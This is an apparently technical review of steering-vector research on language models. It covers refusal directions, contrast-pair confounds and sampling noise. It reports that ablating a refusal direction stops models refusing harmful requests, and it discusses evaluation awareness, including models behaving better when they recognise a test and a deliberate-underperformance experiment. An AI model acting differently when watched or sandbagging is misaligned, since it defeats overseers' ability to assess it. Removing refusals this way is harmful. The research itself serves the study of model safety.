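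The researchers tested seven models on 450 harmful and 500 harmless requests. The table below covers four of the models. Each cell gives the percentage of harmful requests refused, then the percentage of harmless requests refused.

| Model | No steering | Behaviour vector always added | Behaviour vector added on condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hermes 2 Pro | 19.3 / 1.0 | 98.0 / 91.8 | 83.3 / 2.4 |
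| Qwen 1.5 1.8B | 45.8 / 0.0 | 100.0 / 96.4 | 90.7 / 2.2 |
| Danube 3 | 46.2 / 0.6 | 77.1 / 46.0 | 69.8 / 1.8 |
| Qwen 1.5 32B | 80.7 / 3.0 | 84.4 / 80.6 | 86.7 / 3.2 |

Completion contrasts can capture refusal even in a model that rarely refuses. Hermes refused fewer than one in five harmful requests, so a contrast between harmful and harmless prompts would have contained little refusal. The completion pairs included refusals by design, and the resulting vector made Hermes refuse nearly everything.

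The behaviour vector could not have served as the detector, because both sides of its pairs contain the same harmless instructions and nothing in them distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones. The condition vector, however, might have been able to cause refusals. Arditi and colleagues induced refusal with a vector from harmful and harmless prompts, though they extracted it from activations after the request and chose it for its effect on refusal. Lee and colleagues leave comparing methods for extracting refusal vectors to later work.

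Topic differences are not a confound when a vector is meant to recognise topics. In a second experiment, the researchers had a language model rewrite ordinary instructions to fit five categories, keeping the first word and the approximate length. "Write three adjectives that describe a day" became "Write three aspects of copyright law" in one version and a request for the steps of a heist in another. A condition vector for legal questions built from these prompts captures topic by design, and the researchers could use it to make a model refuse only legal questions. It is less clear that the general harmfulness condition captures harmfulness, because its training and test prompts came from the same two sources and the detector may have partly learned to tell those sources apart.

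The test for refusal was also somewhat loose. An answer counted as a refusal if a classifier labelled it as one or if it contained a word from a list that included "sorry", "harmful" and "illegal". A vector built from refusing openings could raise this count by making those words more likely, without making the model refuse more often. The list caused few false positives on unsteered harmless answers, where the rates were 5.2% or lower in every model, but no vector was promoting the listed words in those answers.

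### One direction or more than five

In *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (October 2026), Wang and colleagues compared the two designs using 200 pairs of each kind for Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B. One set contrasts harmful with harmless prompts to capture what they describe as refusal triggered by safety training. The other contrasts refusing with complying answers to harmless questions to capture what they call refusal in general contexts. For the second set, a model wrote five refusals and five helpful answers to each question, and a judge model checked that each answer refused or complied as intended.

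They tested sets of 1, 2, 3 and 5 directions to find how many it takes to control refusal. A set of $k$ directions spans a subspace, which is a line for $k=1$ and a plane for $k=2$. Adding now means pushing the activation by a chosen amount along each direction, and ablation means removing the part of the activation that lies in the subspace. If refusal needs $t$ directions, control should improve as $k$ rises to $t$ and then level off.

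The researchers took the difference between each pair's activations at the last token and extracted directions from these differences in three ways. K-means sorts the differences into $k$ clusters and uses the average of each, so with one cluster it gives the difference of means. Singular value decomposition (SVD) finds the directions along which the differences are largest, and principal component analysis does the same after subtracting the average difference.

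To test addition, they steered on 50 harmless requests and counted coherent refusals. To test ablation, they used 50 requests in each of four settings and counted coherent answers that no longer refused. They sampled three answers per request.

| Test | Harmful-harmless contrast | Refusing-complying contrast |
|---|---|---|
| Adding, harmless requests | One direction achieves nearly the full effect | In Llama, control levels off only after three k-means directions |
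| Ablating, harmful requests | One direction is enough | Ineffective in Llama; damages coherence in Qwen |
| Ablating, harmful requests with an instruction to refuse harmful ones | One direction is enough | Ineffective in Llama; damages coherence in Qwen |
| Ablating, harmful requests with an instruction to refuse everything | Little effect | Ineffective in Llama; damages coherence in Qwen |
| Ablating, harmless requests with an instruction to refuse everything | Little effect | Ineffective in Llama; damages coherence in Qwen |

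The researchers conclude that refusal from safety training needs one direction, whereas five directions do not capture refusal in general contexts.

For the harmful-harmless contrast, k-means, SVD and principal component analysis (PCA) all worked in Qwen, but PCA failed in Llama. PCA discards the part of the refusal difference that all the pairs share, so it can find refusal only if that difference varies between pairs, as it may in Qwen.

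With completion pairs, Llama still refused after five k-means directions were ablated. This is a stronger result than it may seem, because the ablation removes the ordinary difference-of-means vector along with four other directions. That vector is the overall average of the differences, which is a weighted average of the cluster averages, so it always lies in the k-means subspace.

The Qwen result is weaker. Coherence started to decline when the researchers ablated three or five directions from either contrast, so only the results for one and two directions allow a fair comparison.

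### Other differences between the two designs

Two things could explain why ablating five directions didn't stop refusals. Refusal may occupy more than five dimensions, or the five directions may have little to do with refusal, in which case ablating more like them wouldn't help either. Several features of the completion design make the second explanation plausible.

The most important change is probably token position. The last token of a prompt comes just before the model refuses or complies, while the last token of a completion comes after the answer is finished. A vector taken from the end of a completion may represent having just refused, or a closing offer of help, so removing it may not affect the decision the model makes at the start of its answer.

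Lee and colleagues read the activations over the opening words instead, and one direction made several models refuse over 90% of harmless requests. Reversing its sign also reduced refusal for selected kinds of request. A completion contrast can therefore produce a single effective direction, though the comparison isn't exact because they steered many layers at once, subtracted instead of ablating, and did not require answers to be coherent. Chua and colleagues also used early tokens for their completion contrast. In the late layers, the resulting direction aligned with the refusal direction derived from prompts, though their method may have created part of that match.

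The questions behind the completions were also all harmless, and the model refused them because of an instruction. In the other contrast, safety training produces the refusals. Joad and colleagues found different directions for different reasons to refuse, so the two designs might have produced different vectors even if the researchers had read both at the same token.

The answers also vary more than the prompts do. Helpful answers to 200 different questions differ greatly in content. SVD and principal component analysis favour directions with large variation, so their second to fifth directions could mostly reflect the topics of the helpful answers. Increasing $k$ would then add topic information to the subspace instead of more of the refusal concept.

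Wang and colleagues ablated only in the middle third of each model's layers, so they would have missed a refusal signal that forms later. Khindkar and Povarova found that some of the language of refusal seems to appear in Gemma's later layers. Ablating the harmful-harmless direction worked despite the same limit, but a contrast between finished answers may depend more on that language.

A crossed design would separate these explanations. The researchers could measure both contrasts just before or at the first words of the answer, and add a completion contrast on harmful requests. If five directions taken from the opening words of a refusal still failed, the evidence for a more complicated representation would be much stronger.

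They found that ablating the harmful-harmless direction stopped the model from refusing harmful requests, but had little effect once an instruction told it to refuse everything. Only the reason for refusing differed between the two cases, so this finding doesn't depend on comparing the designs. An instruction can evidently make a model refuse without using the direction that safety training relies on.

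### Different vectors with similar circuits

Vectors from different contrasts may still act through the same parts of the model. Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha tested this in *What Drives Representation Steering?* (April 2026) by comparing three refusal vectors in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B. The first is the difference between the mean activations on harmful and harmless prompts. The other two were trained on responses by gradient descent, one to make refusing answers as likely as possible word by word, and the other to make a desired answer more likely than its opposite. These two use similar data to completion contrasts but are not computed by subtracting activations.

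Adding any of the three vectors raised the models' refusal rate on harmless requests from at most 1% to at least 97%. Yet the cosine similarities between the vectors were only 0.10 to 0.42.

To trace the effects, Cheng and colleagues treated the model as a network of attention heads and MLPs joined by edges, where an edge carries the output of one component to the input of a later one. They compared steered and unsteered runs on the same text and estimated how much each edge contributed to changing the next word. They called the most important edges a circuit and tested it by steering the model while holding every other edge at its unsteered value. They accepted the circuit if it recovered at least 85% of the effect. For the difference of means, reaching that threshold took 900 of 8,790 edges in Gemma and 13,500 of 124,441 in Llama, or about a tenth in each.

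The circuits for the three vectors had about 90% of their edges in common, measured as a share of the smaller circuit. Two random circuits, each containing a tenth of the edges, would share about 10%. A circuit found with any one of the vectors also recovered most of the effect of the others, while random circuits of twice the size recovered less than 10%.

*Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms* also finds that refusal steering depends on part of the network. In four models, 28% to 48% of the upstream components reproduced 88% to 101% of the effect, and steering only the remaining components mostly failed to cause refusals. These shares are larger than a tenth, but they are shares of components, not of the connections between them.

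Two steering vectors can have low cosine similarity and still work through the same mechanism. Suppose that two vectors of length 1 contain the same amount $s$ of a refusal component and are otherwise perpendicular. Their cosine similarity is $s^2$, which is also the component's share of each vector's squared length. That share would be 42% for a similarity of 0.42 and only 10% for a similarity of 0.10. The rest of each vector could be completely different and have little effect. Consistent with this, Cheng and colleagues could set about 85% of the entries in Gemma's vectors and about 96% in Llama's to zero and keep most of the effect. The entries that mattered most overlapped between vectors more than chance would predict.

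### One mechanism or one output?

Any vector that makes a model write "I cannot" has to change the same next-word prediction, and the circuits are defined by their effect on that prediction. Cheng and colleagues also added all three vectors at the same layer (15 in Gemma and 12 in Llama), so the vectors could act through the same later components. Some overlap was therefore likely whatever the vectors represented. Random circuits are a weak control for this. A better one would be a vector at the same layer for an unrelated behaviour, such as answering in German, but the study covered only refusal. If that vector's circuit also overlapped with the refusal circuits by 90%, the overlap would reflect the general route from that layer to the output.

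The training data could also have made the vectors more alike. The complying answers to harmful requests came from the model steered with the difference-of-means vector, so the two trained vectors learned partly from text that this vector helped produce. The low cosine similarities show that the directions still differ, but the training data may have made them more likely to rely on the same circuit.

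The signals passing through the shared circuit also differed somewhat between vectors. The researchers calculated each vector's direct contribution through individual attention heads and converted it into the words it promotes. One head in Gemma's layer 16 promoted words like "forbidden" for all three vectors. A head in layer 25 promoted words about harm for the difference-of-means and preference-trained vectors, but not for the vector trained word by word.

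Refusal steering works mostly through the content that attention heads pass along, rather than through which tokens they attend to. When Cheng and colleagues fixed every head's attention pattern at its unsteered values, steering lost only 8.8% of its effect, averaged over three models. It lost 64% when they instead fixed the content at its unsteered values. A refusal vector therefore seems to need little from the rest of the text, since it supplies much of the content itself. This helps explain how vectors with little in common can all cause refusals.

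A contrast can increase refusal even if it contains no answers. In *AutoLexSteer*, Wang, Cowley and colleagues used lists of associated words to build a vector from "comply" to "refusal". On requests that Llama-3.1-8B should have declined, the vector raised the score for the intended behaviour from 0.46 to 1.66. The score rose much less on ordinary requests, from 0.08 to 0.28.

The ablation evidence makes it unlikely that all refusals share one mechanism from start to finish. If every refusal passed through one direction, removing the harmful-harmless direction should also have stopped the refusals that Wang and colleagues obtained by instruction. The evidence better fits a model in which several triggers, such as harmfulness or an instruction, activate a partly shared set of later components that write the refusal. Adding a vector can activate those components from many starting points,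 so a vector that induces refusal is weak evidence of which trigger the contrast captured. Tracing the circuits of unsteered refusals, some caused by harm and others by an instruction, would show more directly where the triggers meet.

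## What do wording, answer format and prompt template add to the vector?

Two prompts on the same topic can still differ in grammar, in how they ask for an answer, and in the tokens that a chat template puts around them. Any of these differences can enter a steering vector as a confound. Even when both prompts share these features, so that they cancel in the subtraction, the features can change how much refusal or harmfulness there is to measure.

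### Commands and refusal

Safety benchmarks often phrase their requests as commands. In *Mood Matters*, Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) had a language model rewrite 100 harmful commands and 100 similar harmless ones in seven other grammatical forms with the same meaning. They tested 16 chat models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Every model gave harmful answers more often to at least one of the other forms than to commands.

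The models might have failed to recognise the harm in the rewritten requests. To check, the researchers trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's activations. They averaged the activations over each prompt's tokens, computed one average for harmful prompts and one for harmless ones, and classified each new prompt by which average it resembled more. Trained only on commands, the probe was about 70% accurate on new commands and about as accurate on the other forms, compared with 50% for guessing.

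This probe is closely related to a difference of means. The researchers first subtract the overall average from every activation, so if the training set has equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts, the two class averages are exact opposites. Checking which average a prompt resembles more is then the same as checking the sign of its cosine similarity with the difference of means. The result is therefore fairly direct evidence that a harmfulness vector built from commands carries over to other grammatical forms. However, the vector isn't very accurate on any form, and each held-out set had only about 60 prompts, so a small drop in accuracy could go unnoticed.

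Refusal depended much more on grammar. Klerings and colleagues searched the first five layers of Gemma-2-2B for sparse autoencoder features that were more active on commands than on another grammatical form and that, when strengthened, increased the activation along the refusal direction at layer 15. They focused on a layer 5 feature automatically labeled "imperative forms of verbs and expressions related to actions or commands".

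They then amplified this feature while the model read prompts in the other seven forms. The model refused 49 to 66% of the benign prompts it had previously answered, depending on the form, and all of the harmful ones. As a control, they amplified three random features by the same amounts, which made the model refuse 18% of the harmful non-command prompts on average. They did not run this control on benign prompts, so some of the benign refusals may come from disturbing the model rather than from the command feature, particularly as these prompts were chosen to look harmful.

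Random features are also a weak control, because the researchers had picked the command feature partly for its effect on refusal. A stronger control would use features that are linked to refusal just as strongly but don't respond to grammar. If those had the same effect, the experiment would provide little evidence about commands in particular. Features related to instructions had similar effects in two other models, causing Qwen2.5-7B to refuse 58% of benign prompts and Llama-3.1-8B to refuse 44%, but the researchers had selected these features in the same way.

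Looking at the unsteered model's behaviour avoids this problem. Gemma-2-2B refused 25 of the 100 benign commands. It refused 8 to 17 of the same requests in six of the seven other forms, and 30 in the seventh. But commands don't trigger refusal by themselves, since three other models almost never refused 60 everyday commands unrelated to harm. Klerings and colleagues compare the mechanism to a "soft AND-gate", in which the model is most likely to refuse a request that both looks harmful and is phrased as a command.

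### What a set of commands does to the vector

This kind of interaction, which the additive formula has no term for, makes the refusal gap depend on the grammar of the prompts even when both sides have the same grammar. In an invented example, the refusal feature has a value of 3 on harmful commands, 1 on harmful requests in other forms and 0 on harmless requests, while a command feature has a value of 1 on commands and 0 elsewhere.

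| Harmful side | Harmless side | Refusal gap | Command gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| All commands | All commands | 3 | 0 |
| Half commands | Half commands | 2 | 0 |
| All commands | Half commands | 3 | 0.5 |
| Half commands | All commands | 2 | −0.5 |

When both prompts in each pair are commands, the command feature cancels, so the vector has no grammatical confound. But it contains more refusal relative to harmfulness than it would if the prompts varied in form. A researcher who sees only this vector may conclude that the model links harm to refusal more tightly than it does in general.

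The third design is harder to diagnose because its confound would make the vector look better in a steering test. The vector includes the command feature, and amplifying that feature appears to increase refusal. The confound could also make the model refuse borderline harmless requests because of their apparent grammar. In the fourth design, the confound counteracts refusal, so the vector could look weaker than its refusal component is.

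Using equal numbers of commands and other forms on each side removes the grammatical difference, but sorting the prompts by the model's response can bring it back. Suppose 50 harmful requests are commands and 50 are not, and the model refuses 45 of the commands and 30 of the others. Commands then make up 60% of the 75 refused prompts but only 20% of the 25 accepted ones. The contrast between refused and accepted harmful prompts that Kwon and colleagues use would therefore include a grammatical difference unless the researcher also balanced the forms after sorting.

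The size of the problem probably depends on how developers trained the model. In the three open training collections that Klerings and colleagues examined, 59 to 87% of prompts ended with a command, depending on the collection and training stage. They then fine-tuned two copies of the Llama-3.1-8B base model, one on safety examples written only as commands and the other on examples in varied forms. In the worst of the eight forms, the rate of giving at least one harmful answer in ten attempts was 85% for the model trained on commands and 23% for the model trained on varied forms. The same contrast pairs could therefore pick up much less grammar in a model with more varied safety training.

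### What randomising the answer letters leaves behind

In multiple-choice pairs, the answer letter itself can enter the vector. If a share $q$ of the positive answers are "A" and the rest are "B", the letter contributes

$$q\,(a_A - a_B) + (1-q)\,(a_B - a_A) = (2q-1)(a_A - a_B),$$

where $a_A$ and $a_B$ are the average activations due to the two letters. If "A" is positive in 60% of the pairs, a fifth of the difference between the letters remains. At 50% it vanishes. In 2024, Tan and colleagues therefore randomised both the letters and, in the datasets that used them, the answers "Yes" and "No".

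They computed vectors for 40 datasets in Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat, covering traits such as political views, personality and willingness to accept changes. To measure a vector's effect, they subtracted the model's raw score for the negative answer from its score for the positive one, and fitted a straight line to this difference against steering strength. The slope, which they call steerability, is positive when the vector works as intended and negative when it pushes the model towards the opposite answer.

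Even after randomising, the effect still depended on the answer labels. In some datasets the vector worked better when the positive answer was "A", and in others when it was "B". Models were generally easier to steer towards "Yes" than towards "No", though this also varied between datasets. For some datasets, the labels explained much of the variation in steerability between questions.

Tan and colleagues call this steerability bias. It differs from a model's ordinary bias toward one letter, which would raise that letter's score with or without steering. They suspected that the vectors encode spurious factors, but balancing the pairs brings the letter's average contribution close to zero. A more likely explanation, at least for the letters, is that adding the same vector has different effects depending on which token the model must produce. Balancing the contrast pairs can't fix that, because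 the problem arises when the researcher applies the vector.

The effect also varied widely within datasets for reasons that the labels don't explain. In every dataset, steering had the opposite of the intended effect on some questions, and in several datasets it did so on nearly half. Averaging over questions hides these reversals. For example, if a vector raises the score difference by 3 on 60% of questions and lowers it by 2 on the other 40%, the average still increases by 1.0.

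### Carrying a vector over to a changed prompt

Tan and colleagues then applied each vector to prompts with extra instructions. For a dataset about whether the model thinks people are watching it, they added "You believe you are being watched by humans", or its opposite. They put this either in the system prompt or before the user's question.

Vectors that worked well on the original prompts tended to work well on the changed ones. The rank correlation between steerability before and after the change was 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen. However, steering was weaker on average after the change, especially in Qwen. The rank correlation doesn't reflect this drop because it measures only how closely the datasets kept their order, and it would be perfect even if every vector lost half its effect.

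Tan and colleagues also recomputed the vectors from prompts with different instructions, and the more the instructions changed the unsteered model's answers, the less similar the vectors were. The rank correlation between the change in answers and the cosine similarity of the vectors was −0.63 in Llama and −0.86 in Qwen. So a sentence that appears on both sides of every pair, and should cancel, can still change the vector's direction if it changes what the model is inclined to do. In the command example, the shared grammar similarly affects how strongly the model reacts to harm.

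### Seven ways to prompt for the same behaviour

Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, varied the format of the contrast pairs while keeping the behaviours fixed. They used 36 of the same kind of multiple-choice dataset and the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model. Each prompt could include up to three components:

- an answer letter already filled in at the end
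- an instruction to show or avoid the behaviour
- five worked examples with answers that show or avoid it

Any combination of at least one component makes the two sides differ, which gives seven prompt types. If the prompt includes a filled-in letter, the researchers read the activation at that letter, where the choice is already in the text. Otherwise, they read it at the last token of the prompt, where the model is about to choose. They computed each vector from 250 training questions and tested it on 500 plain questions, so the test format was always the same.

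Every prompt type shifted answers in the intended direction on average, and none was clearly better than the rest. All were unreliable, with 29 to 43% of test questions moving the wrong way, depending on the prompt type. The share of reversals varied more between behaviours, from 3% of questions in one dataset to about 50% in another. For the six behaviours hardest to steer, some prompt types shifted answers the wrong way on average.

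Despite their similar scores, the vectors often pointed in different directions. For the same behaviour, the cosine similarity between vectors from two prompt types ranged from 0.07 (nearly perpendicular) to 0.86. The most similar vectors came from prompts that shared a filled-in answer letter and at least one other component. Braun and colleagues suggest that vectors with and without the letter differ because producing an answer letter and producing the token after it require different computations.

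The instructions and examples probably also contribute to the vector. Instructions to accept or resist changes to one's goals differ in wording, and the model may also represent which one it received. Five worked examples add their own wording and a pattern of answers for the model to continue. These components need not be part of the behaviour the vector is named after.

In Braun's thesis, the effects of vectors from different prompt types were strongly correlated across the 36 datasets, often above 0.8, so a behaviour that was easy to steer with one type was usually easy to steer with another. The correlations across individual questions were much more mixed. The effects of the vectors from the five examples alone were negatively correlated with those of several other types, so these vectors tended to help more on questions where those types helped less.

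The mixed correlations suggest that the prompt format changes which parts of the behaviour, or which confounds, the vector contains. If the vectors differed only by random noise around one shared concept, they should mostly succeed on the same questions. Similar average scores are therefore poor evidence that two vectors represent the same concept. However, these results come from multiple-choice tests on a single older model, and a format that doesn't affect which letter the model chooses might still affect its free-form answers.

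### Chat templates

Chat templates usually appear on both sides of a contrast, so their tokens cancel, but they determine where a researcher can read the activations. Akar points out that templates differ in their number of tokens, which can change the best position for extracting a vector. For the refusal directions that Klerings and colleagues used, the selection procedure of Arditi and colleagues chose the last token of the template for Llama-3.1-8B and the fourth from last for Qwen2.5-7B. Copying a position number from one model to another could therefore mean reading a token with a different role, which can change whether harmfulness or refusal dominates the vector.

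The template also changes how the model behaves. *As a Language Model* (2026) compares eight base models with their instruction-tuned versions, with and without the template, and measures how they talk about themselves. The template makes the tuned models more likely to add disclaimers about being a language model. Without the template, the tuned models' activations were on average only 38% of the way from those of the base model to those of the tuned model with the template. Steering three of the models along a direction for disclaimers produced much the same voice.

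Without the chat template, a model is only partly in its usual chat state. It also refuses less, as Zhao and colleagues noticed, so a contrast between harmful and harmless prompts would contain less refusal. If only one side of the contrast has the template, the vector will include the template itself and probably some of the model's tendency to say it is an AI. That tendency could easily be mistaken for refusal, because models often mention being an AI when they decline.

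### Evaluation awareness as a second case

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell a test from ordinary use. It matters for safety because a model that recognises a test might behave better during it than with real users. Tests tend to have numbered options and more formal questions than ordinary requests, so a vector meant to represent "being tested" may instead represent that format and wording.

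*Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (Singh and Chaudhary, 2026) studies six models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. Its contrast prompts come from *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues, 2025). A typical prompt asks "Are you aware that this is a performance evaluation?" and offers "Yes" and "No" as options A and B, in varying order. The positive text ends with the letter for "Yes" and the negative text with the letter for "No". The steering vector is the usual difference of means.

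Singh and Chaudhary read the activations at the closing parenthesis after the chosen letter, where the model has processed the answer but the text hasn't ended. They had found that reading at a fixed position often picked up padding or an end-of-text marker, so they adjusted the position for each model. The parenthesis was the third token from the end in the Gemma 3 and Llama 3 models and the second from the end in the Phi-3 models.

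Both texts in each of these pairs contain the same question in the same layout, so the multiple-choice formatting and the mention of a test should cancel, leaving the difference between saying yes and saying no. In the examples that both papers give, "Yes" is always the positive answer, so the vector may largely represent agreement. Adding questions such as "Is this a real user's request?", where "No" would be the positive answer, would let agreement cancel too.

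Singh and Chaudhary checked the vectors by using them to separate test prompts from ordinary ones in another dataset. They measured this with the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen test prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen ordinary one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The AUROC was close to 0.5 in most layers of most models. It reached 0.79 in the best layer of the 12-billion-parameter Gemma model but fell to 0.46 in the next. This drop is odd because each layer only adds to the residual stream.

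Some layers of Phi-3 Medium scored as low as 0.22, so the vector separated the prompts fairly well but the wrong way round. Singh and Chaudhary plot the distance from 0.5 as the strength of the signal, so these layers count as strong. The sign matters for steering because subtracting such a vector could make the model treat more prompts as tests.

Nguyen and colleagues had better results with the same kind of contrast in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. Their vector reached 0.816, compared with 0.584 for a classifier based on prompt length and 0.598 for one that counted special characters. Prompt length and special characters alone therefore can't explain its performance. However, the vector misclassified some ordinary requests as tests when they resembled benchmark mathematics questions. Steering with it also had almost no effect. In one experiment, the researchers told the model to do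 badly on purpose. Steering recovered less than 5% of the lost accuracy, while adding a sentence to the prompt recovered 83%.

### From format to context as models grow?

Singh and Chaudhary's main finding is that small models detect tests by their format, while larger ones also consider the context. They based this on the models' explanations and an analysis of individual tokens, not on the steering vectors. They asked each model to judge whether a text came from a test and explain why, then had a second model classify the explanations.

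| Model | Formatting or artificial-looking details | Reasoning about the purpose, or recognising a known benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 96% | 1.5% |
| Phi-3 Mini | 90% | 4.5% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 94% | 4.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | 69.5% | 16% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 66% | 32.5% |
| Phi-3 Medium | 60% | 37% |

The token analysis fits this pattern. In Phi-3 Mini, the most influential 5% of tokens accounted for about 70% of the signal for "evaluation", compared with about 45% in Phi-3 Medium, so the larger model seems to draw on more of the text. But Singh and Chaudhary acknowledge that a model's explanation may not match what it computes, and a larger model may simply be better at writing sophisticated explanations. Even the largest models cited surface features most of the time.

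Size mattered less in a broader study, *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026), which tested how well 37 open models could recognise tests. A tenfold increase in parameters raised the AUROC by only about 0.07, while instruction tuning raised it by 0.05 to 0.17 within a model family. On prompts that separated format from context, the best score fell from 0.714 to 0.622, and some of the stronger models dropped to about chance. These results suggest that format still dominates the answers of many models above the smallest sizes. They don't refute a shift in the cues that models use, since a model can change its cues without becoming much more accurate.

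Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, had created those prompts by crossing the two properties. Benchmark questions and ordinary user requests make up the usual contrast. The other two groups are user requests rewritten in benchmark format and conversational prompts that stand in for informal tests. Let $\mu_{BE}$ be the average activation on benchmark questions, $\mu_{BD}$ the average on the rewritten user requests, and $\mu_{CD}$ the average on ordinary user requests. The usual contrast then splits into

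$$\mu_{BE} - \mu_{CD} = (\mu_{BE} - \mu_{BD}) + (\mu_{BD} - \mu_{CD}).$$

The first bracket varies the context within the benchmark format, and the second varies the format within the context of ordinary use. The usual contrast gives only their sum, so we can't tell from it which is larger.

Devbunova trained probes on Llama-3.1-8B using logistic regression rather than a difference of means. Logistic regression fits the direction that best separates two groups. The table gives the share of each group that the probes classified as tests.

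| Prompts | Probe trained on the usual contrast | Probe trained on all four groups |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| User requests in benchmark format | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| Conversational test prompts | 0% | 100% |
| Ordinary user requests | 0% | 0% |

The first probe had learned almost nothing but format. Rewriting user requests in a formal, academic tone without the benchmark layout barely changed its output, which suggests that it was detecting layout rather than style. Devbunova had also matched the benchmark questions and ordinary requests for length, but that control left format as a confound.

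The second probe's success is harder to interpret. Both of its sets of ordinary-use prompts came from the same collection of user requests, while its test prompts came from other datasets. The probe could have learned to recognise the kinds of requests in that collection, rather than whether a prompt is a test. Checking it on test and deployment prompts from new sources would settle this.

Other results suggest that models represent more than layout. Nayan and colleagues trained a probe on one set of prompts and tested it on reworded versions of other prompts. Its AUROC stayed above 0.98, even where the rewording made the models' own answers worse than chance. But rewording a request changes it less than moving it into benchmark format does, so the probe may still have relied on cues that the rewording left in place.

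*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) builds its direction from only 16 pairs, each presenting the same task as a user's request for help and as part of a test. The two versions match in style, length and topic, which keeps the layout confound out of the pairs. However, the test versions can refer explicitly to a benchmark, so the direction may partly represent words about testing. A model can also recognise a test from a prompt that never mentions testing, and the vector may miss those cases.

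## How many pairs are needed, and what does adding more fix?

Researchers have built steering vectors from as few as one pair of prompts and as many as 10,000. A larger set reduces noise, the part of the vector that depends on which texts were sampled. It doesn't remove a confound, because a property that differs systematically between the two sides will differ in the extra texts too.

### How noise depends on sample size

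As the numbers of positive and negative texts from the same sources grow, the difference of means converges to a fixed vector $\Delta$, the sum of all the feature gaps, including confounds. With $n_+$ positive and $n_-$ negative texts, the researcher gets $\hat v = \Delta + \varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is sampling noise.

Let $\Sigma$ be the covariance matrix of the activations on one side. Its trace, $\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma)$, is the average squared distance between an activation and the mean of its side. Averaging $n$ independent activations divides this variance by $n$, and the variances of the two averages add up:

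$$\mathbb{E}\lVert\varepsilon\rVert^2 = \mathrm{tr}(\Sigma)\left(\frac{1}{n_+}+\frac{1}{n_-}\right).$$

In thousands of dimensions, random noise is nearly perpendicular to $\Delta$. By Pythagoras, the squared length of $\hat v$ is then about $\lVert\Delta\rVert^2 + \lVert\varepsilon\rVert^2$, which gives

$$\cos(\hat v, \Delta) \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + \mathrm{tr}(\Sigma)\left(\frac{1}{n_+}+\frac{1}{n_-}\right)/\lVert\Delta\rVert^2}}.$$

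The formula assumes that the two sides vary equally, that the noise spreads over many dimensions, and that the texts are independent. Pairs that reuse the same text are not independent. Lee and colleagues made their 10,000 completion pairs by combining 100 instructions with 100 openings of each kind, so the noise from the wording of the openings shrinks only as much as it would with 100 pairs.

In the earlier invented example of harmful and harmless prompts, $\lVert\Delta\rVert^2$ was 14.5. Suppose $\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma)$ is 100. The table gives the estimated vector's expected cosine similarity with $\Delta$ and with three of the features.

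| Prompts per side | $\Delta$ | Refusal | Harmfulness | Topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.61 | 0.44 | 0.32 | 0.25 |
| 32 | 0.84 | 0.61 | 0.44 | 0.35 |
| 128 | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Unlimited | 1.00 | 0.73 | 0.53 | 0.42 |

Adding more prompts brings the vector closer to both refusal and topic, in the same proportion. Its similarity to refusal never exceeds 0.73, regardless of the number of prompts.

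Adding more pairs reduces accidental imbalances. If a researcher randomises which answer letter is positive in each pair, a vector made from 16 pairs typically contains about a quarter of the difference between the letters by chance. With 250 pairs, that falls to about 6%.

### Why matched pairs may need more data, or less

Matching the topic makes $\Delta$ shorter, which is Petrov's explanation for why topic-matched directions fail. Suppose matching made $\Delta$ a tenth as long in the invented example and left the noise unchanged. Then $\lVert\Delta\rVert^2$ would fall to 0.145, and the cosine similarity with $\Delta$ would drop to 0.15 with 32 prompts per side and 0.29 with 128. Getting back to 0.95 would take 12,800 prompts per side.

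Good matching also reduces the noise, however. If both texts in a pair are about network security, whatever that subject adds to the activations appears on both sides and cancels, even in a small sample. For $n$ pairs, the formula becomes

$$\cos(\hat v, \Delta) \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + \mathrm{tr}(\Sigma_\delta)/\left(n\lVert\Delta\rVert^2\right)}},$$

where $\Sigma_\delta$ is the covariance of the differences within pairs. If the two sides vary equally and the two texts in a pair share a proportion $\rho$ of their variation, then $\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma_\delta) = 2(1-\rho)\,\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma)$.

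| Contrast | Variation shared within pairs | 32 per side | 128 per side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmatched | None | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| Matched, $\Delta$ a tenth as long | None | 0.15 | 0.29 |
| Matched, $\Delta$ a tenth as long | 90% | 0.43 | 0.69 |
| Matched, $\Delta$ a tenth as long | 99% | 0.84 | 0.95 |

If matching makes $\Delta$ ten times shorter, it also has to cut the variance of the noise a hundredfold, or the same number of pairs will estimate the direction of $\Delta$ less accurately. This comparison slightly understates the benefit of matching, because the two kinds of contrast have different targets. If the matched $\Delta$ were pure refusal, then with 128 pairs and 90% shared variation, the matched vector would have a cosine similarity of 0.69 with refusal, almost the same as the unmatched vector's 0.70. More pairs would keep improving the matched vector, while the unmatched one is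 already close to the highest similarity it can reach.

### The variance theorem for concept vectors

The concept activation vector, used to study image classifiers, is closely related to the steering vector. It points from random examples towards examples of a concept such as "striped". *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (Wenkmann and Garreau, 2026) proves that its variance falls roughly in proportion to $1/N$, where $N$ is the number of random examples. For a difference of means, the variance is exactly $\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma)/N$, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the random examples. Halving the typical length of the error therefore takes four times as many random examples.

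They checked the rate with 10 to 300 random examples on images, tables, text and image-text combinations. The models they used included a small language model. The variance fell at about the predicted rate throughout, most closely with the difference of means. For a stable direction, they recommend using that method with as many examples as resources allow.

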